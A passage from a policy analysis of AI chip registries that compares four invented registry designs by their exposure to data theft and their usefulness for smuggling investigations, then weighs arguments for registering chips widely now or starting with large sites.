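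The service must not have a master key, or it becomes another account that opens everything. Each compartment should check every request itself, even one that comes from the service. The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) recommended this approach, called zero trust, for federal systems generally.

A cheaper version is a help desk, which officials considered for Scattered Castles in 2010. Its staff would search the closed database on request and pass on the results, so other agencies wouldn't need accounts. Answers would take longer, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to recruit one of the staff.

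## How the choices work together in whole registry designs

Compartments protect only the data a designer has decided to collect. That decision involves choices about location, thresholds, history and names, and some of these choices work badly together. To see which ones, suppose four complete designs each hold the invented registry's data and face the same theft and the same investigations.

### Four designs

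The joined record has one entry per chip, with its serial number, street address and end-user. Huizenga's record clause would allow this design if the Secretary took "location" to mean an address. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide version, in which makers register every high-performance chip at the factory and a central registry stores its ownership, transfers, location and declared purposes.

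The regional record also has one entry per chip, but it gives the region and the owner instead of an address.

The large-site register lists the 200 sites above 1,000 H100-equivalents and leaves out the 800 small ones. One file holds the owners' names, another holds the addresses, quantities and serial numbers, and a separate authority keeps the key that links them. The United States already requires similar records, without separating them this way, from data centers it has approved in advance to receive chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that these "Data Center Validated End Users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year, whereas the general export record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs.

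The owner-total register has one entry per owner, listing its name, an emergency contact, its chip total in H100-equivalents and the regions where it has chips. Operators deposit a code for each exact address, keep the addresses themselves and reveal them on demand. A log of transfers, with serial numbers, stays in an offline archive for five years.

A few assumptions keep the comparison simple. Only the owner-total register keeps a history, and the other designs overwrite old entries. Every design that records an owner also records its ultimate parent. The end-user is always the site's owner, and no owner has two sites in the same region. As before, the 445 owners are five large firms, 40 medium-sized firms with three medium sites each, and 400 small companies with two small sites each.

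### One theft and three investigations

In the theft scenario, a foreign intelligence service copies everything on the main system but doesn't get the key to the large-site register, the offline archive or the operators' own files. The service already has a list of data centers with their rough sizes, and it knows who owns the 20 giant ones.

One investigation begins when an H100 turns up in a country under a US arms embargo. Its last declared holder was one of the 400 small companies. In another, officials suspect that a single company has quietly bought 50 of those companies, along with their 100 sites and 10,000 chips. The last is the prosecution of a distributor three years after it sold chips to a front company.

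| | Joined record | Regional record | Large-site register | Owner-total register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sites where the thief can match owner and address | 1,000 (100% of computing power) | 60 (71%) | 24 (68%) | 60 (71%) |
| Rough exposure score | 4,000 | 3,020 | 645 | 910 |
| Chip in a forbidden country | Holder and address in minutes | Holder and region in minutes; address from the operator | No entry | Holder and earlier sellers in about a day; address from the operator |
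| Owner with many small holdings | Total and all 100 addresses | Total in each region | Nothing | Total and number of sites |
| Prosecution after three years | Last holder only | Last holder only | Nothing, unless the last holder had a large site | Every reported sale |

The thief can match the same 60 sites from the regional record and the owner-total register, although the owner-total register doesn't divide totals by region. That omission doesn't help because the invented registry is so regular that a firm with 15,000 chips in three regions almost certainly has 5,000 in each. The thief can rebuild the regional figures and then guess among buildings of the right size. Real companies are less regular, so the omission would hide more about them. In every column, 20 of the matches are giant sites whose owners the thief already knew, so the thief learns 980 new matches from the joined record,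 about 40 from the regional record or the owner-total register, and about four from the large-site register.

The exposure score counts a region as one-fiftieth of an address because each region has 50 sites. The regional record scores more than three times as high as the owner-total register, mainly because it lists every serial number. Someone who steals those numbers could put a lawful chip's number on a smuggled chip. The large-site register scores lowest, but only because it omits many sites and stores names separately. Someone who steals it would still get the exact address, size and serial numbers of the sites with 97 percent of the computing power.

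The large-site register has no entry for the chip in the forbidden country because the holder was small. Officials have to ask Nvidia for the first buyer and then trace the resales from business to business. American gun tracers take 9.3 days on average to do the same for a gun. If the chip had come from a medium site, officials would have had its address in minutes and its owner as soon as the authority with the key replied. The owner-total register is a day slower than the joined record because staff have to fetch the archive. That delay probably does little harm, since nobody outside the office knows that officials are looking. Demanding the address is riskier because it warns the operator.

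A thinner file does as well as a detailed one for the owner with many small holdings. Under the owner-total register, the parent had to declare 10,000 chips, and the 100 deposited codes show that it has 100 sites. If the parent has hidden the purchases behind 50 companies, none of the four designs links those companies directly, but the joined record would offer the best clues. In real data centers, where companies rent space beside one another, an analyst might notice the 50 names in the same few buildings. The owner-total register would contain only 50 unremarkable entries of 200 chips each.

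The joined record does badly in the prosecution because it overwrites earlier holders and keeps only the latest. Officials would have the front company's name but no proof of who supplied the company. The same five-year archive would fix this, and because it is offline, adding it would give this thief nothing more. A designer can therefore keep history with either precise or coarse locations.

### Choices that weaken or repair each other

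A limit on an owner's total is the natural fix for a per-site threshold, but it is harder to apply when names are kept separate from the chip file. In the large-site register, the authority with the key can add up an owner's sites only if the chip file lists them, and the threshold has removed the small ones. The parent could file its own total instead, which would add just one entry to the invented registry because each of the 350 other small companies has only 200 chips. But officials would have no list of sites to check that total against, so they would have to compare it with chipmakers' sales to all 50 subsidiaries. The owner-total register avoids this problem by keeping names and totals together, but anyone who steals the register gets both.

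A registry that records only a site's region depends on a right of inspection. If the suspect company refuses to name its building, officials need an average of 20.5 visits, costing about $61,500, to find a small site. If they have an enforceable right to get the address and enter the building, they need one visit. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department accept company attestations instead of on-site audits, so a registry of regions could leave officials with neither an address nor a way into the building. They might get the address through the bill's power to compel information, but that power would not let them enter.

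Inspectors have to request more information before a visit when the registry contains less. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first uploads its export license, its inventory with serial numbers, a rack map and the names of the employees accompanying the visit. Each request gives a dishonest operator time to prepare. Officials with the regional record or the archive already have serial numbers, so they could skip the inventory request and ask only for the address. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest running signal-delay checks continuously as the first test and reserving visits for risky exports or odd results. This suits a coarse registry, because officials would need addresses only for the chips that failed.

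How long records are kept matters most for the design with the least data online. The owner-total register has no serial numbers outside its archive, so if officials deleted the archive after six months, they couldn't link a chip found abroad to a holder who had bought it a year earlier. Under the earlier delay model, a six-month archive would cover only 28 percent of cases. With the joined record, officials would still have the latest holder's name.

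Short retention of sales records also makes it harder to lower the threshold later. Suppose the 80,000 chips at the invented registry's small sites arrived evenly over five years, and officials then decide to list them but have only two years of sales records. Those records would cover 32,000 chips, and officials would have to rely on holders to report the other 48,000.

### Registering widely now or starting small

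The argument for registering widely from the start comes mainly from advocates of international controls. Aarne and Petrie favor a low threshold, and Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *The Closing Window* that governments should identify stocks of chips now, at home and abroad. Supporters of the Chip Security Act share this urgency, but most of them want checks on exported chips rather than a census of all chips. They include the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Heritage Foundation, which argues that nobody knows where America's most important chips go. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology, and presumably expect some of the resulting work, also back the bill, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026), which relays NBC News.

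The opposite argument, for a small registry, draws on critics of the Act, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group TechNet, Nvidia and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. Their published objections concern tracking features on chips more than lists of owners, so they support this argument only indirectly. But their worries about what tracking could lead to and how attackers might use it also apply to a registry.

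Advocates of early registration start from the premise that chips are spreading and that governments can't reverse this. Barnett writes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing fast, through both lawful sales and smuggling, and that wide proliferation "might be effectively irreversible". But in his summary table he rates the loss of track of existing hardware as only "difficult" to reverse, and reserves "almost impossible" for things like progress in algorithms and the release of dangerous models.

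Aarne and Petrie make the best objection, even though they want a low threshold. They expect that a later census could fairly easily reach very high coverage by using makers' records and any government registries that exist by then, because ownership is concentrated. They concede that perfect coverage would be very hard, particularly if governments helped companies falsify records, but think officials could reduce the computing power missing from the census to about the level of other minor sources, such as consumer chips.

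Whether that remainder matters depends on the registry's purpose. Based on figures from Scher and colleagues, a site with 100 H100s would need 117 days to complete a training run of the size their treaty would ban, so a treaty body would worry about each of the 800 small sites. An export agency cares which country the chips are in, and 100 chips in a permitted country are not a violation.

Another premise is that officials can follow new chips more easily than sold ones, which is true at the factory. The research group Convergence Analysis, writing before the 2024 election, estimated that the United States could enforce registration at manufacture by dealing with two or three companies, since Nvidia and AMD had over 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips. But makers already know their first buyers, so registration at that stage adds little. A registry would add more by recording later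 resales, which would be harder to enforce. The same analysis found no American precedent for making two foreign companies report a transfer between them. Requiring such reports would take a drastic expansion of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US export controls to some goods made abroad, and would probably provoke allies.

A registry that opens in 2027 will also miss chips smuggled into China before then, unless someone finds them by other means. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably already brought in between 100,000 and one million H100s.

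The third premise is that nobody can say how much proliferation would be too much. Barnett argues that governments may therefore recognize the limit only after passing it, and should act early. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund makes a more immediate case for acting early, estimating that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024 alone. It calls further feasibility studies a delay tactic, because the trade groups oppose deployment and then cite the lack of deployment as evidence against the technology.

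The trade groups reply that moving too fast also carries risks. In a July 2025 letter quoted by Transformer, they asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) warns that rushing unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips. Their technical doubts are less convincing now that Nvidia requires many customers to use its own tracking software. The feasibility dispute also has little bearing on the owner-total register, because a list of owners and totals needs no new chip feature.

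A harder objection is that acting early under uncertainty can also do permanent damage. Officials can't retrieve a stolen list, whereas they can add a missing owner later, with effort. Announcing a wide registry could also encourage the secret stockpiling it is meant to reveal. Barnett expects that governments anticipating a ban on advanced AI might hide stockpiles of chips, and a registry presented as the first step toward such a ban could prompt the same response.

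Those who would start small assume that registers outgrow their purpose, and some of the best evidence for this comes from supporters of chip registries. Convergence Analysis presents registration as groundwork for later rules, such as mandatory security features on chips or limits on how much computing power an organization may have. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes unique chip numbers and a registry the first phase of a Secure Chips Agreement. Custody records and random audits follow, then features on the chips, and finally support for international inspections. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a similar sequence in the Chip Security Act, where location checks come first, followed by a study of further mechanisms, such as throttling a chip's performance, that could become mandatory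 within two years.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law fears that such a sequence ends in a kill switch that attackers could use, and that a flaw in the location feature could expose chips in American military and government systems. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers by pointing to the bill's clause on kill switches. A register that grows because a legislature votes for the next phase also differs from one that grows because officials quietly find new uses for it. Belfield's plan is openly the first kind, so a critic can oppose it phase by phase.

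Older registers offer mixed evidence on whether registers expand over time. The American archive of records from closed gun dealers kept growing despite a legal ban on a gun registry, but the register of radioactive sources still covers only two categories after long pressure to widen it.

Registers can be shrunk. Congress cut the FBI's retention of approved gun purchases from 90 days to one, and the EU's highest court struck down the telephone data rules entirely. But these reductions took a statute and a lawsuit, and without such pressure old data tended to stay. The chemical security tool that intruders entered in January 2024, for example, was still online six months after its legal authority had lapsed. A registry law could set a date on which officials must delete the file unless the legislature renews it, which would also give the agency a reason to publish evidence that the registry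 works.

The last premise for starting small is that the first 200 entries provide most of the registry's benefit, since they cover 97.3 percent of the computing power in the invented registry. Treaty advocates partly agree. Scher and colleagues would have governments monitor clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, the same limit as in the large-site register, before their treaty takes effect, but they would go on to smaller clusters within months. The premise is weak for export enforcement even at the start, because smugglers tend to work through small companies.

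Barnett also suggests that governments could shorten the disputed part of the list by limiting direct sales to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centers instead. Fewer small holders would then need registering, but small companies would depend on cloud providers, and officials would have to find suspicious renters through those providers' customer records.

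Much of the dispute eases if governments decide coverage and detail separately. The owner-total register covers all 445 owners with less exposure than a regional record of every chip, so a government worried about missing holders could start there and add addresses only if investigations showed a need for them. A government that prefers the large-site register could widen it later, but only if makers and resellers keep their sales records, with serial numbers, until then. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's five-year rule, a company could destroy its records of a January 2027 sale as early as January 2032.
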